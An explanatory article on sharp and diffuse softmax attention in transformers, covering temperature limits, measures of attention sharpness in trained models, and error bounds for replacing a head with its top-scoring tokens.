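# Sharp and diffuse attention as limits for analysing transformers

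## What an attention head computes and when it becomes simple

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each token. Two kinds of component in the network's layers update these vectors. Feed-forward blocks work on each token's vector separately. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, each by taking a weighted average over the tokens available to it.

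The average is easy to write down in two extreme cases. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, the output is close to a copy of information that token carries. If the weight spreads over thousands of tokens, the output is close to an average over the whole text, and no single token matters much. Many heads fall between these extremes, but researchers often treat a head as though it were at one of them because the mathematics is much easier there. How large an error this can cause depends on the details of the average.

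### Queries, keys and values

The definition of attention now in general use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, learned in training, to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every visible token $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then exponentiates every score in the row and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The output is the average of the values $v_j$ under those weights:

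$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_{ij}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which equals 1 in a standard head. In a model that generates text, token $i$ attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their exponentials are zero.

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads, and its values determine what it moves. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the attention weights as already legible to people, who can plot them, and the values as opaque, because a value is a dense vector whose entries need not stand for anything a person could name. However, the weights make the head's output harder to estimate than the values do, because all of the nonlinearity is in the softmax that produces the weights. With the weights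 held constant, a head is a linear map, and *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that even the product of two heads then behaves like a single head.

### Turning the temperature up and down

The table gives the attention weights and output for a row of four tokens with scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 and scalar values 10, 2, 4 and 0. It shows three inverse temperatures, with the two limits above and below them.

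| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | Weight, score 3 | Weight, score 2 | Weight, score 1 | Weight, score 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| limit $\beta \to 0$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 7.26 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 | 9.95 |
| limit $\beta \to \infty$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The ratio of two weights is $e^{\beta \times \text{difference}}$. If one score is 1 lower than another, its weight is therefore smaller by a factor of about 1.1 when $\beta$ is 0.1, 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and 148 when $\beta$ is 5. The vocabulary comes from physics, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) traces the softmax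 to Boltzmann's work of the 1860s, where temperature governs how evenly a system spreads over its possible states.

A trained head usually has no separate temperature setting, but scaling its queries and keys has the same effect. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this to push a softmax head towards the sharp limit, by scaling up the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is also a choice of temperature. Vaswani and colleagues observed that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. They suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are too small for training to work well. Their heads had $d_k = 64$, so undivided scores would have had a standard deviation of 8, and two scores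 one standard deviation apart would have differed in weight by a factor of about 3,000. Dividing by 8 reduces that factor to 2.7, though training can still raise it by lengthening the queries and keys.

### Three idealized kinds of attention

Theorists have names for the extremes of attention. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to the top-scoring token and breaks ties by position, usually in favour of the leftmost token. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among all tokens tied for the top score. Uniform attention gives each of the $n$ visible tokens a weight of $1/n$.

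Unique-hard and average-hard attention differ only when there are ties, but the difference determines which one is the large-$\beta$ limit of softmax. If the example row is changed to 3, 3, 1, 0, unique-hard attention gives the weights 1, 0, 0, 0. Softmax gives the first two tokens equal weight at any temperature, and its weights approach ½, ½, 0, 0 as $\beta$ grows. The limit is therefore average-hard attention, and *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) states the limit with equal shares over the tied maximisers. The theorem in Cotterell and colleagues' notes puts all the limiting weight on the top entry with the lowest index. This is correct only for rows without ties, and their own proof gives ½ and ½ for two tied tokens.

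Near-ties also cause problems. If the second token scores 3.01 instead of 3, either kind of hard attention moves all the weight to it. A softmax with $\beta = 5$ gives it about 51%, and $\beta$ would have to reach about 460 to give it more than 99%. How closely softmax matches hard attention depends on $\beta$ times the gap between the top score and the next distinct one. Even when this product is large, the match isn't exact. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that softmax weights are never exactly 0 without masking, and never exactly 1 unless there is only one position to attend to.

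Uniform attention differs from the other limits because a softmax head can produce it exactly, at any temperature, by giving every token the same score. It is also a special case of average-hard attention, which Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) call "saturated" in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. They point out that average-hard attention reduces to hard attention when one token has the top score and to uniform attention when all tokens do. They also define a weaker version in which each head is either unique-hard or uniform. Even this version lets a head help count, for instance to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, which unique-hard attention cannot do for strings of every length.

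### Why anyone approximates a head

All the weights in a row share one denominator, which includes a term for every visible token, so no token's contribution can be worked out without the others. Suppose a fifth token with score 3 joins the original row at $\beta = 1$. The sum of exponentials rises from 31.2 to 51.3, and the first token's weight drops from 0.64 to 0.39, although its own query, key and score have not changed. Averages over many texts are even harder to work out, because the average of a ratio is not in general the ratio of the averages.

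Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, write that theorists turned to hard attention because functions like $e^x$ are awkward to work with. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) defines another way to simplify attention, called "denormalized" attention, which keeps the exponentials but omits the division. A small transformer can reproduce such a head, but the construction needs a feed-forward block between each head and the step that adds the heads together, and standard transformers have no block there.

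Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes and how, meet the same obstacle. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. These heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text. Gibson measured their denominators on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants. With the denominators fixed, the six heads together become a linear sum over the surrounding tokens, and the tokens that push a given neuron up or down can be identified from the network's weights. One neuron separated Commonwealth English ("favour", "colour", "BBC") from American English ("favor", "color", "Texas").

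The simplification works well for one that looks so crude, but it does not hold for every text. Some of the six heads give extra weight to stop words, such as "the", and program code contains an unusual proportion of them. On programming texts, the denominators of two heads were therefore far from their usual values, so constants calibrated on ordinary prose would have been wrong for code. Researchers working on mechanistic estimation, which aims to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of by running it on samples, need to know about such errors in advance. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat random sampling, but for wide networks with random weights and no attention heads.

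### Controlled approximations

An approximation is controlled when its error cannot exceed a small quantity that one can measure. Applied mathematicians call this quantity a small parameter.

The softmax denominator supplies a simple example. Replace the sum of exponentials by its largest term. All $n$ terms are positive and none exceeds the largest, so the sum lies between the largest term and $n$ times the largest term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$ gives

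$$s_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j e^{\beta s_j} \;\le\; s_{\max} + \frac{\log n}{\beta},$$

a standard inequality that *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) proves in one line. For the row 3, 2, 1, 0 with $\beta = 5$, the middle quantity is 3.001. The approximation puts it at 3, and the inequality allows an error of up to 0.28. With $\beta = 0.1$ the true figure is 15.4, so 3 is a terrible answer, but the inequality now allows an error of 13.9, and nobody who had checked it would have relied on the approximation. The small parameter here is $(\log n)/\beta$, judged against the size of the scores, and finding it takes no knowledge of the text.

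This controls the logarithm of the denominator, but not the head's output. If a thousand tokens tie for the top score and $\beta = 100$, the logarithm, divided by $\beta$ as above, is within 0.07 of the top score. But the head's output is an average of a thousand values and need not be close to any of them.

*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper on fast algorithms, gives a bound that does extend to the output. The method first subtracts the top score from every score in the row, which leaves the output unchanged and makes the largest exponential equal to 1, so the denominator is at least 1. It then discards tokens that score more than $L$ below the top, with $\beta$ already folded into the scores. Each discarded token contributes at most $e^{-L}$ to the denominator, so the denominator changes by at most $n e^{-L}$, and the numerator by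 at most that times the largest value. With 10,000 tokens and $L = 20$, the denominator changes by at most about 0.00002. The bound holds for any text, but it does not restrict how many tokens remain, and a useful limit needs a short description as well as a small error. In a diffuse row, nearly all tokens may score within 20 of the top, and then the approximation is extremely accurate but simplifies almost nothing.

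Many successful approximations have no such bound. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) discusses the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a relation between them. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs up to $N$. The known corrections raise this by about 30%, and the corrected formula appears to agree with the data. The same argument gives the same estimate for pairs $x$ and $x+1$, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculation doesn't use this fact, so it can't distinguish the good estimate from the absurd one.

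Gibson's procedure contains a step of each kind. Before fixing the denominators, Gibson splits every score into a part due to position and a part due to content. Gibson measured the error this introduces and found that it typically moves about 5% of the attention weight to the wrong tokens. Up to a scale factor, the resulting error in a neuron's input is at most that fraction of the range between the largest and smallest contributions a token could make. This step is therefore controlled, at least on texts like those measured. Treating the denominators as constant relies on the new text resembling the calibration text, so that step is closer to the presumption about primes.

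An adjustable parameter also can't always be taken close enough to its limit for the approximation to be accurate. *Many-Body Open Quantum Systems* (2024), a physics review, describes families of approximations that approach the exact answer as one parameter grows. It reports that some of them generally could not be made to converge, because the computation grows too fast or the error shrinks too slowly.

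### Two candidates for a small parameter

For a sharp head, the natural quantity to treat as small is the weight outside the top tokens. If the head gives 99.3% of its weight to one token, the other tokens share the remaining 0.7%, so they have little influence on the output unless their value vectors are very large.

For a diffuse head, the candidate small parameter is one over the number of tokens that matter, which researchers estimate with the participation number (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). The hope is that an average over many tokens varies little from sample to sample, as in an opinion poll. Gibson's argument for stable denominators has this form, and in it a sum of squared weights determines how much a denominator is likely to vary. But the argument models the tokens as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Tokens in real text are not independent, so an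 average over them can vary more than their number suggests. The candidate for sharp heads needs no such assumption.

Both candidates are pure numbers. Bretherton's lecture notes for a course in applied mathematics explain that only quantities without units can meaningfully be called small, and that no universal rule fixes when a parameter is small enough. In the example row at $\beta = 5$, the weight outside the top token is 0.007, which most people would accept as small. At $\beta = 0.1$ the row is almost uniform, but one over the number of tokens that matter is still 0.25, because there are only four tokens. At $\beta = 1$, the setting of a standard head, the weight outside the top token is 0.36 and one over the number of tokens that matter is 0.48.

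## Measuring how sharply a head attends

We can judge the sharpness of a row of four attention weights by eye, but we need a summary number for a row of 100,000. Two standard summaries, both estimates of how many tokens a head attends to, can differ by a factor of more than 600 on the same row.

### From the top weight to the participation number

The simplest measurement is the top weight, the largest attention weight in the row, but it can miss sharp attention that is split among a few tokens. For example, the top weight is 0.5 both for a head that splits its attention evenly between two names and for a head that gives half its attention to one token and spreads the rest over a book. Counting the tokens needed to reach a fixed share of the weight distinguishes these heads. *SUS backprop* (Pankov and Harik, 2025) uses a share of 90%, which takes two tokens in the first head and most of the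 book in the second.

In a standard head, a gap of $g$ means that each token below the top gets at most $e^{-g}$ times the top token's weight. But the gap doesn't measure how many such tokens there are or how far each one's score falls below the top. With enough of them, their combined weight can exceed the top token's, however large the gap.

Attention entropy takes in the whole row. With $a_j$ for the weight on token $j$, it is

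$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j .$$

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, compute the attention entropy, $H$, for each row and average over rows. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it equals $k$ when $k$ tokens share the weight equally.

The participation number, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, also equals $k$ in that case. Physicists call the sum of squares the inverse participation ratio, and Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) use it under that name in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is the logarithm of the participation number. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) takes the square root of the sum of squares over a whole attention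 matrix and calls it concentration.

For any row of attention weights, the reciprocal of the largest weight is at most the participation number, which is at most the exponential of the entropy. All three are equal when some set of tokens have equal weight and the rest have zero weight.

### One token ten points above the rest

Suppose one token scores 10 and every other token scores 0, in a head with inverse temperature 1. The top token's exponential is about 22,026 and each other token's is 1, so with $n$ tokens the top token's weight is about $22{,}026/(22{,}026 + n - 1)$.

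| Measurement | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 | 10 |
| Top weight | 0.957 | 0.181 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.48 | 9.91 |
| Entropy divided by $\log n$ | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 1.6 | about 20,000 |
| Participation number | 1.1 | 31 |
| Tokens needed for 90% of the weight | 1 | about 87,800 |

With 1,000 tokens, the head is sharp by every measurement. With 100,000 tokens, the gap is unchanged, but the other tokens together have more than four times the weight of the top token, and the two effective counts differ greatly.

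The sum of squares and the entropy disagree because they average different quantities. If we pick a token at random, with probability equal to its attention weight, the sum of squares is the average weight of the token picked. In the longer row, 18% of picks land on the top token, which has a weight of 0.18, and the rest land on tokens with weights of about 0.000008. The top token therefore contributes nearly all of the average of 0.033, whose reciprocal is 31. Entropy averages the logarithm of one over the weight. That logarithm is 1.7 for the top token and 11.7 for each of the others, so the others contribute 9.6 of the 9.9 nats.

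The right number to use depends on the approximation. Replacing the row by its top tokens drops the weight on all the others, and neither effective count measures how much that is. Someone who used the participation number to decide how many tokens to keep would keep 31 and retain 18.1% of the weight, hardly more than the top token has alone. The useful numbers here are the top token's weight and the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the total.

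The participation number determines whether the output can be treated as a stable average over many tokens. If the values are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_j a_j^2$, which is $\sigma^2$ divided by the participation number. In the longer row, the output therefore has a standard deviation of about $0.18\sigma$. Using the exponential of the entropy instead would give $0.007\sigma$, about 25 times too small, because that count is barely affected by the one token whose value still moves the output.

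Most papers report the entropy $H$, but its exponential appears in neither error estimate. The top weight is always at least $e^{-H}$, so a very low entropy guarantees a sharp row, but a high entropy doesn't rule out a token with 18% of the weight. Zhai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on entropy for scores of a given overall size. A row with one high score and all others equal attains this bound, so the row of 100,000 tokens is about as concentrated, by entropy, as scores of that size allow.

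The participation number can also make attention look sharper than it is. Giorlandino and Goldt study untrained heads with random weights, in the limit of infinitely long text, and let the spread of the scores grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$. Below a critical scale of the scores, the inverse participation ratio goes to zero. Above it, the ratio tends on average to 1 minus the critical scale divided by the actual scale, which is ½ at twice the critical scale. They interpret a ratio that stays above zero as a sign that only a limited number of tokens matter. That is right in their model, but the ratio would also stay above zero for a row that kept 18% of its weight on one token and spread the other 82% over an ever longer text.

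The participation number and the exponential of the entropy stay close when no token scores far above the rest. For 10,000 scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, they are about 3,700 and 6,100 respectively. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, use rows of this kind to warn against judging sharpness by the number of large weights. Only about nine of the 10,000 weights exceed 14 times an equal share, so a plot of the row would show a few bright spots on a dark background. But it takes about 61% of the tokens to make up 90% of the weight.

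### Measurements of trained models

Pankov and Harik counted the tokens needed to make up 90% of the attention weight in each head, averaging over 1,000 texts. They did this for every head in Mistral-7B and in three OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In most heads, the count grew more slowly than the length of the text. In a few it grew almost in proportion to the length, and in some it levelled off, shrank or oscillated. With about 2,000 tokens of text, the average share of tokens needed was about a tenth in most layers. The share was highest in the lowest layers and rose slightly again at the top.

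Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *DashAttention*, also found denser early layers and sparser middle ones in a model that uses their own sparse attention mechanism. But early layers aren't always denser. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), layers 2 and 3 of LLaMA-1B are among the most concentrated, along with several deep ones. The model's lowest-entropy layers average 1.0 to 1.4 nats and its highest-entropy layers 2.3 to 2.8, so the extremes correspond to about 3 and 16 tokens. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) maps entropy by layer and head, and finds very similar patterns in two Qwen3 models that differ in size but have the same number of layers and heads, and a different pattern in LLaMA3.2-1B.

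Average attention entropy depends heavily on whether the first token is included. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) report an average of 1.21 nats for LLaMA-8B, equivalent to attending equally to 3.4 tokens. Without the first token, the average is 2.61 nats, or about 14 tokens. The first token is an attention sink that receives 71% of the weight on average, so the lower figure mostly reflects how much the heads attend to it.

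The same head can also be sharp on one query and diffuse on the next. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots entropy for each query and distinguishes "rigid" heads, where it stays below a tiny value such as 0.00001 nats for every query, from "dynamic" heads, where it changes with the query and the context. Average entropy therefore describes a rigid head well but may not match any actual row of a dynamic head. Entropy also varies with the task, and *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) gives some evidence that it is a useful guide for sharp approximations in practice. Across task categories, average entropy had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of top-scoring tokens needed for 95% of normal performance.

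Context length affects measured sharpness the most. Yang and Li tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. For each head, they counted the attention weights larger than a tenth of the largest one. Heads that focus on the first token or on a few others typically had 1 to 7 such weights, while the broader heads common in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS had 12 to 19 at the longest contexts. In each model, the count grew more slowly than the text length in at least 96% of the heads they could assess.

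This result is less favourable to sharp approximations than it seems, because the count is relative to a top weight that can itself fall. In the worked example, the count is 1 at both lengths. Yang and Li fitted the distribution of scores at 4,000 tokens and used it to predict how many tokens would cover a given share of the weight at 128,000. The prediction was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5. A head found to be sharp on short prompts therefore has to be measured again on long ones.

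*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed the same queries as the text grew from 8,000 tokens to 64,000. The model had 345 million parameters and standard full attention, and was trained at a length of 8,000 tokens. The average absolute change in entropy was 2.64 nats, which counts heads that became sharper as well as those that became more diffuse. A uniform row would have gained only $\log 8$, or 2.08 nats. A row that starts out sharp can gain more than that even if its scores stay the same. In the worked example, entropy rises by 9.4 nats while $\log n$ rises by only 4.6. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on longer sequences have lower entropy at every length tested.

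None of these measures show which tokens get the weight. Hu and colleagues compared two sparse architectures in which each query attends to a fixed number of text blocks. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, entropy changed by only 0.22 nats in the first and 0.15 in the second, but at 32,000 tokens the first model retrieved a single planted item 25% of the time and the second 100%. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) also found, in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, that sharpness did not fully explain why models with wider heads retrieve better.

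### Common mistakes

Averaging attention rows before taking the entropy makes heads look more diffuse than they are. If a head always attends to the previous token, every row has an entropy of zero, but each row puts its weight on a different token, so the average of 1,000 rows is nearly uniform and has an entropy of about 6.9 nats. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns against this and traces it to Jensen's inequality. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Computing the entropy of each row before averaging avoids the problem.

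The same applies to averaging over heads. Huang and colleagues prove that a weighted average of softmax heads disperses as the text gets longer, if the scores stay bounded. They point out that some sparse attention methods average heads in this way before choosing which blocks to read. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating entropy before averaging over heads.

Averaging over heads can hide how much they differ, even when each head's number is correct. If nine heads attend to one token each and a tenth attends to 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1,000 tokens and the geometric mean is 2.5, but no head is near either figure. Pankov and Harik found this split in real models, and the ratio between the two means kept increasing with length. Averaging entropies over heads and then taking the exponential gives the geometric mean. LLaMA-8B's average of 1.21 nats, which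 converts to 3.4 tokens, is therefore a poor guide to its widest heads, and a histogram over heads is safer.

Entropies can't be compared directly across different lengths. A uniform row has an entropy of 6.9 nats over 1,000 tokens and 11.5 over 100,000, and even within one text, later rows cover more tokens than earlier ones. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) initially found that high-entropy tokens drew on much more distant parts of the text. The pattern weakened when the analysis was limited to the first 512 tokens of each response, which suggests that position and context length had produced part of it.

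Dividing each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This compares each row with a uniform row of the same length, but it doesn't remove every effect of length. Huang and colleagues note that for bounded scores the ratio tends to 1 as the text grows. The ratio also doesn't show how many tokens share the weight. It is 0.5 both when 10 tokens out of 100 share the weight equally and when 100 out of 10,000 do. Bounding an error requires that number as well as the ratio.

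Ties make both the gap and the top weight unreliable. If two tokens tie for the top score and every other token is 20 points lower, the gap is 20 but the top weight is only about ½. Near-ties make the gap small even when a few tokens hold most of the weight. With scores of 10 and 9.99 and 998 tokens at 0, the gap of 0.01 suggests that a sharp approximation would fail, yet the top two tokens hold 98% of the weight. Rounding can also create ties. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, values between 8 and 16 are multiples of 1/16, so scores of 10 and 9.99 both become 10. Yang and Li recomputed their scores in 32-bit precision and broke the remaining ties by position. Breaking ties this way orders the tokens for counting but leaves their weights equal.

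## Replacing a sharp head by its top tokens

The simplest approximation to a sharp head replaces its output with the value vector of the top-scoring token. All of the error comes from the attention weight on the other tokens. The length of the text and the gap between the highest and second-highest scores limit how large that weight can be.

### How large the gap has to be

Number the tokens so that token 1 has the top score, with no ties, and let $g$ be the gap. At $\beta = 1$, every other token has at most $e^{-g}$ times the weight of token 1. There are $n-1$ such tokens, and token 1's own weight is at most 1, so the total weight outside the top token, $\delta$, satisfies

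$$\delta = 1 - a_1 \;\le\; (n-1)\,e^{-g}.$$

Because the weights sum to 1, the output differs from $v_1$ by $\sum_{j \ge 2} a_j (v_j - v_1)$. If $V$ is the norm (the length) of the largest value vector, no difference $v_j - v_1$ is longer than $2V$, and therefore

$$\|o - v_1\| \;\le\; 2V\delta \;\le\; 2V(n-1)\,e^{-g}.$$

At any other inverse temperature, $\beta g$ takes the place of $g$.

This limit on $\delta$ is informative only when the gap exceeds about $\log n$, because for smaller gaps the limit is at least 1. If the gap is exactly $\log(n-1)$ and all the other tokens tie for second place, the top token has only half the weight. The table gives the gap that guarantees a given limit on $\delta$.

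| Limit on the weight outside the top token | Gap, 1,000 tokens | Gap, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guarantee) | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

In the earlier example, where one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the bound on $\delta$ is 0.045 for 1,000 tokens, and the true value is 0.043. For 100,000 tokens, the bound is 4.5, which is useless because a weight can't exceed 1. The true value is 0.82, so the approximation also fails.

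The bound is close at 1,000 tokens because all the other tokens have the same score. When they spread over a wide range of lower scores, the bound is pessimistic, and it is better to compute $\delta$ directly if the whole row is available. The gap is more useful for guarantees about texts the model hasn't yet processed.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, expresses the same bound as a distance between the softmax and hard attention weights, which is at most $2ne^{-g}$. It also describes removing the error by scaling up the queries by a factor $\beta$ until $e^{-\beta g}$ rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this requires $\beta g$ to be about 104.

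### Scores that keep falling away from the peak

The bound depends on the length of the text because all $n-1$ other tokens might have scores just below the gap. Yang and colleagues remove this dependence by assuming that scores fall by at least $g$ with every step away from the top token. The two neighbours then have at most $e^{-g}$ times the top token's weight, the next two at most $e^{-2g}$, and so on. The sum of this geometric series stays bounded however long the text is, so the weight outside the top token is at most $2e^{-g}$ and the error in the output is at most $4e^{-g}V$.

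A step of 5.3 is therefore enough to keep the outside weight below 1% at any length. But with 100,000 tokens and the peak at one end, the lowest score then has to be at least 530,000 below the highest. The constructions in the paper get such a wide range by making either the position information or the inverse temperature grow with the length of the text.

A head can use such a peak for table lookup, reading the value stored at a chosen position $t$. The query holds $t$, the key at position $j$ holds $2j$ and $-j^2$, and the score is $g(2tj - j^2)$. This equals $gt^2 - g(j-t)^2$, a parabola in $j$ that peaks at $t$. The neighbours' scores are $g$ below the peak, and the scores of tokens two steps away are $4g$ below it.

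Uniform attention can compute only the fraction of tokens that have some property, but a transformer can use a lookup to convert that fraction into a count. In this lookup, the value at each position is the position number, so the largest value is $n$. With $g = 3$ and 100,000 tokens, the bound $4e^{-g}V$ allows an error of about 20,000. The actual error is much smaller, because the positions whose values differ most from the correct one are far from $t$ and have almost no weight. Yang and colleagues prove that the error is at most $1.5e^{-g}$ at any length, which is about 0.075 for $g = 3$.

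Imitating unique-hard attention also requires breaking ties, since softmax gives tied tokens equal weight. Suppose the gap is at least 1. Adding $j/(2n)$ to the score of token $j$ favours later tokens, but the bonus never exceeds ½, so no lower-scoring token can outscore a higher one. Multiplying every score by $2gn$ then increases the difference between adjacent tied tokens to $g$, and the $4e^{-g}V$ bound applies. Subtracting $j/(2n)$ instead selects the leftmost token. With $g = 3$, the multiplier is 6,000 for 1,000 tokens and 600,000 for 100,000. A variant that doesn't need the total length in advance uses a multiplier of $gn^2$, or 3 million for 1,000 tokens.

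If the values are 0 or 1, a step of 3 leaves an error of at most 0.2. A feed-forward block can then remove the error before the next layer by sending everything below ¼ to 0 and everything above ¾ to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) has a similar result for values whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. A weight above ⅔ on the target token is enough for a later block to tell these entries apart, because after averaging, an entry of 1 stays above ⅓, an entry of 0 stays between −⅓ and ⅓, and an entry of −1 stays below −⅓.

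Rounding isn't available when values can be any number. For that case, Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about average-hard transformers in general. They take $g$ to be the smallest gap in any attention row of the model, over all texts of length $n$. It is always positive, because there are only finitely many such texts. A softmax model with the same parameters then comes within a chosen error of the average-hard model if its inverse temperature is of order

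$$\frac{1}{g}\,\log\frac{n x}{g},$$

where $x$ is the largest number in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The chosen error can shrink as the text grows, but no faster than some power of $1/n$.

This can require a very large inverse temperature $\beta$. One published construction, which follows a chain of repeated tokens through a text, has a gap of order $1/n^2$, so $\beta$ must be of order $n^2\log n$, or about 6.9 million for 1,000 tokens. That figure omits a constant factor, which Yang and colleagues say depends exponentially on the number of layers. Raising $\beta$ also magnifies errors from earlier layers. If those errors shift each score by up to $\varepsilon$, the weights in a row can change by up to $4\beta\varepsilon$ in total.

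The theorem is useful for extending results about hard attention, such as which formal languages it can recognise, to softmax models. It doesn't show that a trained head at $\beta = 1$ is close to its hard limit.

### Keeping the top k tokens

If several tokens share the weight, the next correction is to keep the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and renormalise, which means dividing the kept weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. Let $\delta$ now be the total weight of the discarded tokens. The full output is $1-\delta$ times the weighted average of the kept values plus $\delta$ times the weighted average of the discarded values. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, subtract the kept average from both sides to get an exact formula for the error:

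$$o - o_k = \delta\,(\mu_{\text{discarded}} - \mu_{\text{kept}}).$$

For the row with scores 3, 2, 1, 0 and values 10, 2, 4, 0, the true output at $\beta = 1$ is 7.26.

| Tokens kept | Weight discarded | Approximate output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 10 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 7.85 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 7.50 | 0.24 |

Only the difference between the two averages matters, so adding 100 to all four values leaves these errors unchanged. Without renormalising, keeping two tokens would then give an error of 12.3, because 12% of the weight is missing from an output of about 107. With the original values, however, skipping the renormalisation gives an error of 0.35, less than the 0.59 with renormalising. *Twilight* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines sparse attention without renormalising. Its error is at most $\delta$ times the norm of the values, so the bound depends on how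 far the values are from zero.

Tzachristas and colleagues also extend the gap bound to $k$ tokens, using the drop from the $k$-th score to the next one. With 10,000 tokens and $k = 32$, a drop of about 15 guarantees that $\delta$ is at most 0.0001. Keeping one token requires a drop of 18.4 for the same guarantee, so keeping 32 lowers the required drop by only about $\log 32$, or 3.5. If the scores decline smoothly, there may be no large drop at any $k$.

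Lin and colleagues avoid relying on a drop by keeping tokens until they make up a fixed share $p$ of the weight, so $\delta$ is at most $1-p$ in every row. They point out that a fixed $k$ keeps more tokens than needed in sharp rows and too few in diffuse ones. But a fixed share can include most of the tokens in a diffuse row.

### How the approximation fails

Keeping only the top token fails when two tokens have almost equal scores. If their values are 1 and −1, the softmax output is close to 0, but hard attention gives 1 or −1. Keeping both tokens solves this.

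A row with many runners-up is harder to fix. Tzachristas and colleagues model the scores as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For long rows, the fraction of tokens that must be kept to discard only a weight of $\delta$ is about

$$\frac{k}{n} \approx 1 - \Phi\big(\sigma + \Phi^{-1}(\delta)\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. To discard at most 1% of the weight, one must keep 91% of the tokens when $\sigma = 1$ and 25% when $\sigma = 3$. In a text of 100,000 tokens, even the second case leaves 25,000 values to average.

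Low-weight tokens with large values can also make the approximation inaccurate, even when $\delta$ is small. Suppose the top token has weight 0.99 and value 1, and another token has weight 0.01 and value 1,000. The output is 10.99, but the single-token approximation gives 1. Judging an approximation therefore requires comparing $\delta$ times the spread of the values with the size of the output.

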